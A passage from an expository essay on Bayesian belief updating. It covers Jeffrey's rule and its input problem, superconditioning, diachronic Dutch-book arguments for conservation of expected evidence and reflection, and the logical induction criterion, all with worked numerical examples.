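Neither Jeffrey's rule nor virtual evidence includes a way to choose its input numbers. Carnap raised this "input problem" in 1957, and said he had once considered relaxing conditioning in the same way as Jeffrey but gave up because he could not solve it. Field suggested that each kind of experience has a fixed strength, which multiplies the odds by the same amount every time. Daniel Garber objected in 1980 that a person could then become nearly certain of something just by looking repeatedly. Suppose one glance at a tablecloth in a dim room raises the credence that it is green from 0.3 to 0.6, which multiplies the odds by 3.5. A second, identical glance would raise it to 0.84 and a third to about 0.95, though the person has learned almost nothing new. Wagner correctly replies that Field's mathematics doesn't need fixed strengths, but this does not solve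 the input problem.

Schwarz (2018), in *Imaginary Foundations*, uses the problem to defend the old idea that something certain lies behind every uncertain perception. He asks how one would design a robot that looks for mushrooms with a light sensor. The same sensor signal can come from a small cube nearby or a large one far away. If the designer fixes the credences that should follow each signal, the robot's earlier knowledge can't affect them. It is better to fix how likely each signal is in each situation and have the robot calculate its new credences by Bayes' theorem, but this is just conditioning on the signal.

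This robot handles repeated glances correctly. In Schwarz's example, it looks at a cloth and starts with credence 1/3 in each of red, green and blue. It then receives a signal that has probability 1/4 if the cloth is green and 1/8 if it is red or blue, which raises its credence in green to 1/2. Having received the signal once, it expects the same signal from the same spot, so a second look barely changes its credences. The robot doesn't need to know how its own circuits work. The signals can enter its memory as labels such as "A", "B" and "C", which Schwarz calls imaginary propositions because they need not describe anything.

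Schwarz's strongest complaint is that, without an account of which credences an experience justifies, Jeffrey's rule may require nothing more than consistency. A chemist isn't free to respond to a litmus strip in any way, but the rule allows a chemist who sees blue to become 70% sure of red. Jeffrey agreed that there are norms about this but didn't state them as part of the rule.

The best argument against treating every such update as conditioning is that people often can't state the necessary credences in advance. In an example from Diaconis and Zabell, someone is about to play a recording of Shakespeare that they know is read by either Laurence Olivier or John Gielgud. Hearing the voice may leave them 80% sure that it is Olivier. To condition on how it sounded, they would have needed prior credences for every way it might sound, given each reader. Few listeners have anything like that.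 It is also hard to say where in the brain the certain signal would be. Demski imagines Jeffrey arguing that each stage of visual processing is a noisy guess based on the stage before, so a signal certain at one stage would be less than certain by the next.

That argument about the brain is weaker for machines. An engineer can decide where the input ends and the reasoning begins, and build the hardware so that signals rarely change after that point. Demski concedes that Jeffrey never showed how to do without such a boundary. The two sides also disagree less than they seem to, because Schwarz doesn't count the robot's tags as beliefs about the world. Its credences about cloths and mushrooms typically change by Jeffrey's rule, and the tags explain where the new weights come from. David Lewis likewise thought that he and Jeffrey were "considering different cases". Lewis recommended conditioning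 for an idealized subject who could never mistake the evidence, while Jeffrey's advice was for fallible people.

Thinking is harder to fit into Schwarz's picture, because no sensor delivers its results. Demski bases his case on thinking, and says that examples with cloths and telephone calls would not have persuaded him. In logical induction, the next day's credences come from a calculation that balances the demands of many traders at once. One could still say that the reasoner learns for certain what its new credences are, and conditions on that. Skyrms noted in 1980 that this trick can imitate any use of Jeffrey's rule. But as Schwarz points out, it doesn't explain why 60% was the right credence to end up with. An input learned with certainty can help explain how perception changes credences, at least in a machine built to have one, but the only such input that defenders of conditioning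 can offer for thinking is the new credences themselves.

### Any change can look like conditioning

The same trick is possible within Jeffrey's rule. Suppose the host's credences that both Ann and Bob came, only Ann came, only Bob came and neither came change overnight from 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4 to 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, for no reason anyone can state. With these four possibilities as the partition, any claim about who came has credence 1 or 0 conditional on each possibility, both before and after the change. Rigidity therefore holds automatically, and Jeffrey's rule returns the new credences because the host put them in as the weights. The change is also an update on virtual evidence, with likelihoods in the ratio 1:8:12:4.

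Any change that doesn't raise a possibility from zero can be described as a Jeffrey update on the finest partition, so Jeffrey's rule on that partition excludes almost nothing. The rule meaningfully constrains an update only when a person commits to a coarser partition, such as whether the strip is blue, and so accepts that the experience left the probabilities conditional on each answer unchanged. A fluid update always violates this condition, called rigidity, for some such partition. Describing it as a Jeffrey update on a finer partition is correct but doesn't show that the change was reasonable.

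Diaconis and Zabell asked in their 1982 paper, *Updating Subjective Probability*, when a change in credence could instead come from ordinary conditioning in a larger space of possibilities, with propositions the person may have no words for. Philosophers now call this "superconditioning". In the tablecloth example, the credence in green went from 0.3 to 0.6. We can add an event, a flicker, that always happens if the cloth is green and happens with probability 2/7 if it isn't. The credence in "green and flicker" is then 0.3, and in "not green and flicker" it is 0.7 × 2/7 = 0.2. Conditioning on the flicker gives 0.3/(0.3 + 0.2) = 0.6.

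The theorem is that such an event exists exactly when, for some fixed number B, no possibility's new credence is more than B times its old one. Here B can be 2. If there are only finitely many possibilities, the condition fails only when a possibility's credence rises from zero. A defender of conditioning can therefore nearly always claim that a person conditioned on something, so a critic learns nothing from the claim.

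Huttegger's *Superconditioning* (2024) shows how permissive this is with the example of a person who is certain of a claim one day and certain of its negation later. Both states can come from conditioning one underlying set of credences on different events, even though conditioning the earlier state could never produce the later one.

Huttegger gets a much stronger condition by considering all the credences a person might end up with, not only the ones they did. Suppose someone has credence 0.5 in a claim and will have either 0.6 or 0.8 after an hour's thought. Either change alone could come from conditioning. But 0.6 and 0.8 could not be the only possible results of learning which item on some list is true, because every weighted average of them is above 0.5. If the possible results were 0.3 and 0.6, weights of 1/3 and 2/3 would give 0.5, and a suitable list could exist. Huttegger proves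 that, in general, the changes fit such a model exactly when the present credences are a weighted average of the possible later ones, with the same weights for every claim.

This gives a feasibility condition for a model that Skyrms proposed in 1984. In that model, a machine's credences shift in ways that its engineer cannot describe as conditioning, although the machine does condition at the level of machine language. Huttegger takes the condition to be necessary for rational learning, since a person who violates it could not have been learning which item on any list was true. He doesn't think it is sufficient, because the propositions in the larger space may be mathematical inventions that correspond to no real evidence, and misleading influences can also satisfy the condition.

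## Today's belief as the expectation of tomorrow's

Huttegger arrived at the condition that present credences must be a weighted average of the possible later ones by asking when a person could have been learning which item on some list is true. His argument therefore applies only to people who claim to be learning something of that kind. In *Diachronic Coherence and Radical Probabilism*, Skyrms (2006) derives the same condition without any model of learning. He assumes only that people should not set prices today and tomorrow that together let a trader make money without risk.

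### Apples and oranges

Suppose anyone can trade any quantity of apples and oranges at the current price, including by selling fruit today for delivery tomorrow. Today an apple costs $1 and an orange costs $3. Tomorrow an orange will cost $1, and an apple will cost either $1 or $2.

A trader can sell one orange for delivery tomorrow, spend $2 of the proceeds on two apples and keep $1. If both fruits cost $1 tomorrow, the trader sells one apple, buys the orange they owe and still has the other apple. If apples cost $2, the trader makes more. The trader needs no opinion about which prices are more likely.

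Trades like these, which yield money today and cannot cost anything tomorrow, are called arbitrage. They are possible because an orange costs three apples today but will cost either one apple or half an apple tomorrow. Any price today from half an apple to one apple would have prevented them.

For more goods, one multiplies each of tomorrow's possible price lists by a nonnegative number and adds the results. The lists made this way form the convex cone spanned by tomorrow's possible prices. Traders can arbitrage the market exactly when today's price list lies outside this cone, a result economists call the fundamental theorem of asset pricing.

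If today's list is inside the cone, then the cost of any collection of goods today is a weighted sum of its possible values tomorrow, with no negative weights. So a collection that cannot be worth less than nothing tomorrow cannot cost less than nothing today. To prove the converse, we can draw each price list as an arrow from the origin. If today's arrow is outside the cone, a line separates it from the cone, and the arrow perpendicular to that line gives the quantities to trade. In the example, the line is the set of prices at which an orange costs two apples, and the perpendicular arrow is "buy two apples, sell one orange".

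### Tickets in place of fruit

Skyrms then replaces the fruit with $1 tickets on claims, so that the prices are credences. If a dollar tomorrow is as good as a dollar today, he can add the dollar to the goods. Its price is 1 on every price list, so the weights must add up to 1. Today's credences must then be a weighted average of tomorrow's possible credences.

The weights have to be the same for every claim. Suppose a mathematician knows that a calculation will leave them with credence 0.2 in each of two conjectures or credence 0.8 in each. Today they have credence 0.3 in one conjecture and 0.7 in the other. Both numbers lie between 0.2 and 0.8, but 0.3 implies a weight of 1/6 on the favorable result, and 0.7 implies a weight of 5/6. A bookie can buy a ticket on the less likely conjecture from the mathematician for 30 cents and sell them one on the other for 70 cents. Tomorrow the two tickets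 will have the same price, so the bookie can close both positions at no net cost and keep 40 cents.

The ordinary laws of probability are a special case. Suppose that tomorrow everyone will learn the truth about two incompatible claims. The tickets on the first claim, the second claim and "one or the other" will then be worth $1, $0 and $1, or $0, $1 and $1, or $0, $0 and $0. In each case the third price is the sum of the other two, so the same must hold today. On this view, the betting argument for obeying the probability laws at a single time depends on a later day when the truth comes out. Skyrms points out that this is a strong assumption, and that under some philosophies of mathematics such a day isn't guaranteed even in principle.

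Mathematicians may never settle whether P ≠ NP, but everyone can find out tomorrow what credence a given mathematician then has in it. A ticket that pays $1 if that credence is above 0.9 will definitely pay out or expire. Bets on a person's later credences are therefore easier to settle than bets on many claims about the world or mathematics, although philosophers have often been suspicious of credences about one's own later credences.

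### Betting on a later credence

Write P_n for a person's credences on day n and P_m for their credences on some later day m. E_n, with a subscript, is the expectation that they calculate on day n, and a plain E is still a piece of evidence. Conservation of expected evidence is the condition that

P_n(X) = E_n[P_m(X)].

Today's credence in X must equal today's expectation of the later credence in X. Demski proves this with a certificate that pays out on day m the person's credence in X that day, in dollars. On day m, a ticket that pays $1 if X is true will be worth exactly as much as the certificate, so the two should have the same price today.

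Suppose an editor has credence 0.7 on Friday that a submitted proof is correct, and will spend the weekend reading it. The editor thinks their credence on Sunday is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.7. Its expected value is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.6, so the editor considers 60 cents a fair price for the certificate. Because their credence on Friday is 0.7, they consider 70 cents a fair price for the ticket. A bookie sells the editor the ticket for 70 cents and buys the certificate from them for 60 cents. On Sunday the bookie collects on the certificate and buys back the ticket at the editor's new price.

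| Bookie's trade | If the editor ends at 0.5 | If the editor ends at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Friday: sell the ticket on X | +70 cents | +70 cents |
| Friday: buy the certificate | −60 cents | −60 cents |
| Sunday: collect on the certificate | +50 cents | +70 cents |
| Sunday: buy back the ticket | −50 cents | −70 cents |
| Total | +10 cents | +10 cents |

If the editor's expectation were above 0.7, the bookie would reverse every trade.

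Because of the Sunday trades, the bookie's gain doesn't depend on what the editor comes to believe. Even if the editor ends at 0.31, which neither of them had considered, the bookie still gains 10 cents. The bookie needs to know only the editor's expectation, which the editor reveals by naming a price for the certificate. So unlike the Lewis–Teller bookie, this one can exploit unplanned changes in belief, as long as the person expects their probability to rise or fall on average.

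If the ticket on X were the only one on the market, the argument about tomorrow's possible prices would not have revealed this mistake. One of the possible later credences is 0.7, so 0.7 is a weighted average of them, with all the weight on 0.7. But the editor gives each of the two later credences a weight of one half, and the certificate lets the bookie bet against those weights.

Conservation requires expected rises and falls in credence to balance, though it doesn't limit the size of a change. Someone who expects further thought to raise their credence on average should therefore already have a higher credence. Suppose a mathematician has credence 0.9 that P and NP differ, and thinks it 80% likely that another year of failed attempts will raise this to 0.92. In the remaining 20% of cases, the credence must fall to 0.82 on average.

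For a person who plans to condition on whether E is true, the condition holds automatically, because the average of P(X|E) and P(X|not-E), weighted by the credences in E and not-E, is P(X). A radical probabilist has to adopt it as a separate constraint. It also applies to changes from thinking alone. The person with ten-cent prices on the digits of pi expects their credence in the digit 7 to move to 1 with chance 0.1 and to 0 with chance 0.9, which averages to the present 0.1. The trades don't require credences in mathematical claims to obey the probability laws, and a logical inductor satisfies a version of the same condition. Over a long sequence of days, the condition makes the credences in a claim a martingale, which affects whether they converge.

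### What a later credence says about the claim

In 1983 the statistician Michael Goldstein, and in 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, proposed a stronger condition:

P_n(X | P_m(X) = a) = a.

A person's current credence in X, conditional on their later credence in X being a, should be a. Van Fraassen called this principle "reflection".

The editor violates it. Suppose the editor's present credence in the proof, given a Sunday credence of 0.7, is 0.7. For the overall present credence to be 0.7, the credence given a Sunday credence of 0.5 must also be 0.7. The editor therefore sees a good chance of becoming less confident but doesn't regard that loss of confidence as evidence against the proof.

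Skyrms derives reflection from the prices of two tickets. A "credence ticket" pays $1 if the editor's Sunday credence in the proof is 0.5. A "joint ticket" pays $1 if the Sunday credence is 0.5 and the proof is correct. On Sunday, the credence ticket will be worth $1 and the joint ticket 50 cents if the credence is 0.5, and both will be worthless if it isn't. Either way, the joint ticket will be worth half as much as the credence ticket, so it should cost half as much on Friday. This ratio of one half is the editor's Friday credence in the proof given a Sunday credence of 0.5, provided that the credence ticket has a price above zero.

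The editor prices the credence ticket at 50 cents and the joint ticket at 0.5 × 0.7 = 35 cents. A bookie can sell the joint ticket for 35 cents and buy half a credence ticket for 25 cents. On Sunday the two positions will cancel, and the bookie will again have made 10 cents.

Conservation follows from reflection by averaging over the possible later credences:

P_n(X) = Σ P_n(P_m(X) = a) × P_n(X | P_m(X) = a) = Σ P_n(P_m(X) = a) × a = E_n[P_m(X)].

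Conservation doesn't imply reflection. Suppose a second editor has credence 0.5 that a proof is correct and expects to end at 0.4 or 0.6 with equal chance. They distrust their own weekend reading, and think the proof is 60% likely to be correct if they end at 0.4 and 40% likely if they end at 0.6. The average later credence is 0.5, so conservation holds for this claim, but reflection fails badly. The editor should either do the reading differently or plan not to rely on it.

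Conservation supplies the missing constraint when it also applies to joint claims such as "the proof is correct and my Sunday credence is 0.4". If the editor will know their own credence on Sunday, their credence in this joint claim will then be 0.4 if their credence in the proof is 0.4, and 0 otherwise. Today's credence in the joint claim must therefore be 0.4 times the chance of ending at 0.4, which is what reflection requires.

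Both conditions assume that the person is willing to trade at the later credence. Someone who expects a drug to distort their judgment before Sunday has good reason to refuse, and philosophers have used such cases to argue that reflection is not a general requirement of rationality.

### Conditioning on average

The editor's weekend had no definite piece of evidence in it. Often a person does know that they will learn whether some claim E is true by day m, but expects other things to happen as well. They may notice something unexpected or simply think more. Demski states, without a proof, that such a person should still agree with conditioning on average:

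E_n[P_m(H) | E] = P_n(H|E),

and likewise for not-E. He warns that the result probably needs further conditions.

Goldstein's later work gives both the conditions and a derivation. Like Hacking, he starts from the point that a person's conditional bets need not match their later beliefs. In *Subjective Bayesian Analysis*, he remarks that he cannot remember a non-trivial Bayesian analysis that followed the textbook procedure, because statisticians go on reading and thinking after they write down their prior credences. He sees no stronger reason for a rule that takes us from old beliefs to new ones than for a rule that produces the old beliefs.

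He links the two days with what he calls the temporal sure preference principle. If a person is sure that on day m they will prefer one small random penalty to another, they should not strictly prefer the other one today. The penalties are in lottery tickets for a single prize, so that changes in the value of money don't affect the comparison. In *Temporal coherence*, Goldstein defends using tomorrow's preferences to constrain today's. Today's preferences cannot constrain tomorrow's, because a person may learn or realize something unforeseen in the meantime. But if they already know what they will prefer tomorrow, that preference will take any such discovery into account.

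People are rarely sure of their future preferences, but there is one kind they can always be sure of. Let h be 1 if H is true and 0 if it is false, let e do the same for E, and let q be the later credence P_m(H). The derivation has three steps:

1. On day m the person knows q. If they must name a number f and pay a penalty of (h − f)², the expected penalty by their credences on that day is lowest at f = q. Any other number costs (q − f)² more.
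2. So for any f whose value they will know by day m, they are already sure that they will not then prefer the penalty (h − f)² to the penalty (h − q)². By the principle, E_n[(h − q)²] ≤ E_n[(h − f)²] today.
3. Now let f = q + b × e for some fixed number b. The person will know this f by day m, because they will know both q and whether E is true. Expanding the square gives

E_n[(h − f)²] = E_n[(h − q)²] − 2b × E_n[e(h − q)] + b² × P_n(E).

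If E_n[e(h − q)] were not zero, a small b with the same sign would make the left side less than E_n[(h − q)²], which the second step rules out. So E_n[e(h − q)] = 0, which means P_n(H and E) = E_n[e × P_m(H)]. Dividing both sides by P_n(E), which must be positive, gives the result.

In *A Note on the Temporal Sure Preference Principle* (2013), Troffaes and Goldstein give a short proof of the inequality in the second step, which they credit to Goldstein's *Prior inferences for posterior judgements* (1997). The proof assumes that the person will know whether E is true, will know their own credence, and will have credences that obey the probability laws on both days. The person doesn't have to list everything that might happen before day m, which Troffaes and Goldstein think people can seldom do.

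The two earlier conditions are special cases. If E is certain to be true, the result is conservation of expected evidence. If E is the claim that the later credence in H will be a, then the expected later credence given E is a, and the result is reflection.

This makes the principle stronger than it looks. It applies only when a person is sure what they will prefer, but anyone who rejects reflection in a particular case must also reject the principle there. Troffaes and Goldstein accept this, giving as examples forgetting and a person who expects to change as Doctor Jekyll changes into Mister Hyde. They say that the principle suits many problems but is not a fundamental condition of rationality. The derivation is therefore best read as showing how much follows from trusting one's later judgment.

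Suppose the doctor from the betting argument, whose credence in an infection given a positive test is 0.8, will also talk to a colleague before deciding. The doctor expects, if the test is positive, to end at a credence of 0.9 with chance 3/4 and 0.5 with chance 1/4. The weighted average is 0.8, so the result allows this, even though neither possible final credence equals the conditional one.

If the average were 0.6, a bookie could exploit the doctor without knowing what the colleague will say. The bookie sells the doctor the conditional ticket on an infection for 80 cents and buys a certificate for 60 cents. The certificate pays an amount equal to the doctor's later credence if the test is positive and refunds its price if the test is negative. After a positive test, the bookie uses the certificate's payout to buy back the ticket and is left 20 cents ahead. As before, a side bet on the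 test turns this into a gain of 10 cents whatever the result.

Goldstein writes the later credence as the conditional credence plus a remainder R, whose expected value is zero both given E and given not-E. He compares conditioning to a climate model, which forecasts the climate but leaves some uncertainty about the real one. The smaller the variance of R, the better a person can use Bayes' theorem to predict what they will actually come to believe.

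Suppose the doctor's test is as likely to be positive as negative, and a negative result would leave the doctor at exactly 0.2. The conditional credence is 0.8 or 0.2, with a variance of 0.09, and the conversation with the colleague adds 0.015, so the test accounts for about 86% of the variance in the doctor's later credence. Also conditioning on what the colleague says would account for more of it.

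All of this assumes that a person has one price for each ticket. Many people would instead buy a ticket only below one price and sell it only above a higher one. Troffaes and Goldstein find that conservation becomes an inequality for these people. Someone who would pay at most 30 cents today violates the inequality if they are sure they would pay 40 cents tomorrow. They don't violate it merely by being sure they would pay at most 20 cents tomorrow, because new evidence can widen the gap between buying and selling prices.

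### Jeffrey's rule needs the same constraint

Because Jeffrey's rule doesn't restrict how the credence in E may change, a person can follow it and still violate conservation, as Skyrms notes. Suppose the chemist with the litmus strip is 50% sure now that it's blue, and knows that a glance will leave them either 70% or 90% sure. Their credence that the solution is alkaline is 0.9 if the strip is blue and 0.2 if it isn't, so by Jeffrey's rule their overall credence that it's alkaline will rise from 0.55 to either 0.69 or 0.83. Both updates are rigid, but a bookie can buy a ticket on blue from the chemist for 50 cents now and sell it back for at least 70 cents after the glance.

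The problem would disappear if the glance were equally likely to leave the chemist at 70% or at 30%. The credence in an alkaline solution would then go to 0.69 or 0.41, which average to 0.55. In general, conservation holds for every H if the expected new credence in E equals the present one, because the rule uses the new credences in E and not-E as weights. The chemist therefore only needs to check conservation for the color of the strip.

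These conditions partly answer Schwarz's complaint that Jeffrey's rule lets a chemist who sees blue become 70% sure of red. Suppose a blue strip looks blue 80% of the time and a red strip looks blue 20% of the time. A chemist who starts out 50% sure of each color plans to become 70% sure of red if the strip looks blue, and 70% sure of blue if it looks red. The chemist's average future credence in blue is still 0.5, so conservation holds for the color. But Reflection requires that their present credence in blue, given that it will become 0.3, be 0.3. It is actually 0.8, because their credence will become 0.3 exactly when the strip looks blue. Reflection rules out the plan only for a chemist who already knows how strips tend to look, so it doesn't solve the input problem for someone with no such opinions.

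With one further assumption, the argument about possible prices leads to Jeffrey's rule. Suppose the chemist glances at the strip in bad light tomorrow, sees it in good light the day after, and throughout learns only about its color. The chemist will end up with either credence 1 in blue and 0.9 in an alkaline solution, or credence 0 in blue and 0.2 in an alkaline solution. Tomorrow's credences must be a weighted average of these two pairs. If the weight on the first pair is c, the credence in blue is c and the credence in an alkaline solution is 0.9c + 0.2(1 − c), which is the value Jeffrey's rule gives. The argument fails without that assumption, as it would for the strip with the ragged edge. Skyrms adds that the case for ordinary conditioning depends on the same kind of assumption, because it too requires the person to learn only whether E is true.

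## Beliefs as market prices: the logical induction criterion

A person can satisfy conservation of expected evidence and reflection and still have terrible credences. These conditions limit how today's credences can relate to expectations about tomorrow's, but they don't determine what the editor should conclude from a weekend with the proof. A program that reasons about mathematics needs a way to get from today's credences to tomorrow's. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) propose a standard for such programs, the logical induction criterion, and an algorithm that meets it. The criterion also uses bets, but it considers betting over an endless series of days and restricts who may bet.

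### The parts of the market

The program has credences in the sentences of a formal language, such as the language of Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for the whole numbers. As before, its credence in a sentence X on day n, P_n(X), is the price of a $1 ticket on X, also called a share of X. A market is a computable sequence of price lists, one for each day. Garrabrant and colleagues picture the program filling in a spreadsheet one column at a time, with a row for every sentence and a column for every day. This picture separates what the program already believes from what it could work out.

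A deductive process outputs more proved sentences each day. By day n, for example, it might have output every theorem of Peano arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters. The program should give a provable sentence a high price long before its proof appears.

The announcements also determine which possibilities are still open. A world here is any assignment of "true" or "false" to every sentence. It is plausible on day n if it respects the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and makes every sentence announced so far true. Until the announcements settle the 87,653rd digit of pi, that digit is a 7 in some plausible worlds and a 3 in others. This definition makes precise the milder standard in Hacking's 1967 work, under which a possibility counts until the person has ruled it out.

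A trader is a strategy that specifies how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell each day, as a function of the prices up to and including that day's. One simple trader compares the prices of a sentence X and its double negation. If "not not X" costs 5 cents more than X, this trader buys 0.05 shares of X and sells 0.05 shares of "not not X". It can profit without any information about what X means.

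The criterion considers only efficient traders, which compute their strategy for day n in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n (polynomial time). A trader with unlimited time could always profit from facts that the program has not had time to compute. Strategies must also be continuous, with no sudden jumps in demand as prices change, because otherwise there might be no price at which buying and selling balance.

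We value a trader's holdings in each plausible world by adding its cash to the value of its shares, where a share is worth $1 if its sentence is true in that world and nothing otherwise. A trader exploits the market if these values, over all days and all plausible worlds, never fall below some fixed amount but have no upper limit.

Suppose the program prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, a trader buys one share a day, and the deductive process outputs the theorem on day 100. On day 99, the shares are still worthless in some plausible world, and the trader is down $49.50 there. On day 100, the theorem rules out that world, and the trader is up $50 in every world that remains. By day 1,000 the trader is up $500, and the profit keeps growing.

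Shares can also become valuable without paying out. A trader that buys ten shares of X at 20 cents and ten shares of Y at 30 cents has spent $5. If the process later outputs "X or Y", the shares are worth at least $10 in every plausible world, even if the axioms never determine which is true.

Exploitation, unlike a Dutch book, doesn't require a guaranteed profit, only limited plausible losses and unlimited plausible gains. Suppose the price of a sentence that the axioms neither prove nor refute sinks toward zero. A trader can buy one share when the price falls below 50 cents, another below 25 cents, another below 12.5 cents, and so on, without spending more than $1 in total. Since the process never refutes the sentence, there is always a plausible world in which all these shares pay, so the trader's plausible gains have no limit. A program can therefore avoid exploitation only if it keeps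 the price from sinking to zero.

A market meets the logical induction criterion if no efficiently computable trader exploits it, given the deductive process. A logical inductor is any sequence of prices that meets the criterion. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process.

Suppose a slow computer program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no single proof covers every input. For each input n, a sentence states that the output is one of these three numbers. The deductive process may confirm that sentence only by running the program, perhaps millions of days after day n. The criterion still requires a logical inductor's price for the nth sentence on day n to approach 1. If the price fell short by some fixed margin on infinitely many days, a trader could repeatedly buy a share at a discount and wait for the proof before buying another, never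 risking more than $1.

The prices of the three separate answers also come to add up to about 1 on day n, long before anyone knows which answer is right. If they persistently failed to do so, some trader would make an unlimited profit.

### A price change without new evidence

A simplified market for one sentence, X, shows how a credence can change when nobody has proved anything. On Monday the market has one trader, A, which demands 0.6 − p shares of X at price p, so it buys below 60 cents and sells above. The program chooses the price at which total demand is zero, so its credence in X is 0.6.

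On Tuesday the program admits a second trader, B, which demands 2(0.9 − p) shares. Perhaps B's strategy relies on a pattern in past theorems that suggests X is true. Total demand is now

(0.6 − p) + 2(0.9 − p) = 2.4 − 3p,

which is zero at p = 0.8. At that price, B buys 0.2 shares and A sells 0.2 shares. The credence in X has risen from 0.6 to 0.8 although the deductive process announced nothing new. The program had simply not taken B's strategy into account before.

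Conditional credences can change in the same way. Suppose the price of a sentence E is 0.5 on both days. On Monday, one trader demands 0.3 − p shares of "X and E" at price p, and on Tuesday another trader also demands 2(0.45 − p) shares. The price of "X and E" rises from 0.3 to 0.4, so the credence in X given E rises from 0.6 to 0.8 while the credence in E stays the same. The change in conditional credence violates rigidity, so this is a fluid update.

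If B's pattern lies entirely in theorems that the process announced long ago, the change is also a case of old evidence supporting a new idea, which Glymour thought Bayesians could not explain. Garrabrant and colleagues say that logical inductors solve his problem only in a weak sense. Their algorithm finds new patterns in old data by trying every polynomial-time method of searching for them, which explains little about how scientists invent theories.

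### How the real algorithm sets prices

The real algorithm has to balance demand for many sentences at once. It takes its traders from a list of every efficient trader. Each entry is a computer program paired with a time limit, and if the program fails to produce a valid strategy within the limit, that trader makes no trades that day. On day n the algorithm considers the first n entries, so the pool grows every day and eventually includes every trader on the list.

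The algorithm then gives the traders budgets. It runs one version of each trader that can lose at most $1 in any plausible world, another that can lose at most $2, and so on, scaling down any trade that would risk more. It combines all these versions into a single "trading firm", weighting the trades of trader k with a budget of b dollars by 1/2^(k+b), so the firm can never lose more than $2. If any one trader could make an unlimited profit, the firm could too, because the other traders' losses are too small to cancel it.

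Finally, the algorithm looks for prices at which the firm has nothing to gain. Suppose each price rose by the number of shares the firm would buy at current prices, or fell by the number it would sell, with the result cut off at 0 and 1. Because demand is continuous, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one list of prices, called a fixed point, stays the same under this adjustment. At a fixed point, the only trades the firm might make are buying shares for $1 or selling them for $0, and it can't profit from either.

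In the market with A and B, the adjustment turns p into 2.4 − 2p, and the only fixed point is 0.8. Repeating the adjustment wouldn't lead there. From 0.6, for example, the price would go to 1 and then alternate between 0.4 and 1 forever. The algorithm instead tries one list of fractions after another until it finds prices at which the firm can gain at most 1/2ⁿ dollars on day n, whatever is true. The firm's total gain over all days is then less than $1, so it doesn't exploit the market, and neither does any trader on the list.

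The algorithm doesn't condition on proofs either. It uses the theorems that the deductive process outputs only to calculate traders' budgets, although a trader's own program may also compute theorems. Once the process outputs X, the worlds in which X is false are no longer plausible. A trader that bought X can then bet more, because it no longer risks losing that money, while one that sold X can no longer win its stake back. The price of X rises to 1 over time, because traders that buy at a lower price keep winning, but it need not jump to 1 on the day of the proof.

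Observations could enter in the same way. Garrabrant and colleagues note that some of the basic sentences could describe the bits in a webcam image, so one program would learn about both mathematics and its surroundings.

### Looking for a proposition to condition on

A defender of conditioning might look for some proposition Z whose discovery explains the move from 0.6 to 0.8. Z would have to be 8/3 times as likely if X is true as if X is false. Demski replies that a logical inductor generally has no such proposition available, with likelihoods from which it could calculate the new price.

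It isn't enough for the program to condition on the arrival of trader B, because the effect of that arrival depends on what all the other traders demand. Even a full description of their demands might not be enough, since there can be more than one fixed point. For example, a trader that follows the crowd by demanding p − 0.5 shares at a price of p has fixed points at 0, 0.5 and 1. Demski concludes that the program would have to condition on the fixed point itself, which is the answer it is trying to find.

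Having several fixed points matters less than it seems to, because an algorithm that tries candidates in a set order always stops at a definite one. But Demski is right about the likelihoods. The 8:3 ratio doesn't help us find Tuesday's price, because we need both prices to calculate it.

This leaves the individual steps of reasoning rather obscure. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) admit in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* that their update mechanism is "not very transparent", and they leave room for a more principled account of how a single inference should change a credence.

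### What conditioning is still good for

A logical inductor also has conditional credences, which come from the ratio formula and are capped at 1 because early prices can be badly inconsistent. If "X and Y" costs 12 cents on day 17 and Y costs 1 cent, the ratio is 12.

Even so, conditioning works in the long run. Suppose we replace each of a logical inductor's prices with the price conditional on Y. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the new prices form a logical inductor for the original axioms plus Y. The theorem also covers adding one more axiom every day. We could start with a logical inductor that has no axioms of arithmetic, condition it on a growing list of them, and get a logical inductor for Peano arithmetic.

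The proof uses a version of the conditional ticket. Suppose Y costs 50 cents and "X and Y" costs 40 cents, so the credence in X given Y is 0.8. A trader in the original market can buy one share of "X and Y" and sell 0.8 shares of Y at no net cost. The shares are all worthless if Y is false, but if Y is true, the trader is in the same position as someone who bought X for 80 cents. So if a trader could exploit the conditional prices, another could use trades like this to exploit the original prices, contradicting the assumption that those prices meet the criterion. The argument requires the price of Y to stay above some fixed positive value, which it eventually does if Y is consistent with the axioms.

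By the theorem, conditioning on a new axiom is safe but not required. If the deductive process outputs Y instead, the program's prices will change through the traders' budgets, and the next day's prices need not equal the old conditional ones.

### Ruined days

Changing a market's prices on finitely many days never affects whether it meets the logical induction criterion. Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate this theorem of theirs with a logical inductor that sets the price of every sentence to zero on day 23 and returns to its usual prices on day 24. It is still a logical inductor because, although traders may make a great deal of money on day 23, the amount is finite, and exploitation requires unlimited profits.

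The criterion therefore never rules out a particular update. Any finite history of prices, however foolish, could be the beginning of a logical inductor, since we can overwrite the first million days of a logical inductor's prices and it will still satisfy the criterion. A reasoner that stops after a million days cannot violate the criterion. This is a serious gap in a theory of rational belief change. The Lewis–Teller bets at least expose a fault in the doctor's plan for one test result.

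Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that a logical inductor may occasionally jump to unwarranted conclusions. They rightly add that it always corrects these errors, but the criterion sets no deadline for the correction.

Their algorithm offers a better reply because it must meet a stricter condition every day. It could set all prices to zero on day 23 only if the trading firm could then gain no more than 1/2²³ dollars, about a hundred-thousandth of a cent. The proof also implies a limit on what each trader can ever win. The firm's total gain is below $1 and its other members can lose at most $2, so trader k with a budget of b dollars wins less than 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars. The limit for the tenth trader with a $1 budget is $6,144.

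This reply is only partly successful. The limit doubles with each place on the list, so it is more than 10³⁰ dollars for the hundredth trader, and the order of the list is arbitrary. The strictness of the daily condition also depends on how sophisticated the traders are. On day 23 the pool has 23 members, and if their programs are too simple to produce any trades, prices of zero will satisfy the condition. Judging a single change of mind still requires conditions that compare one day with another, such as conservation of expected evidence.

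### Who gets to bet

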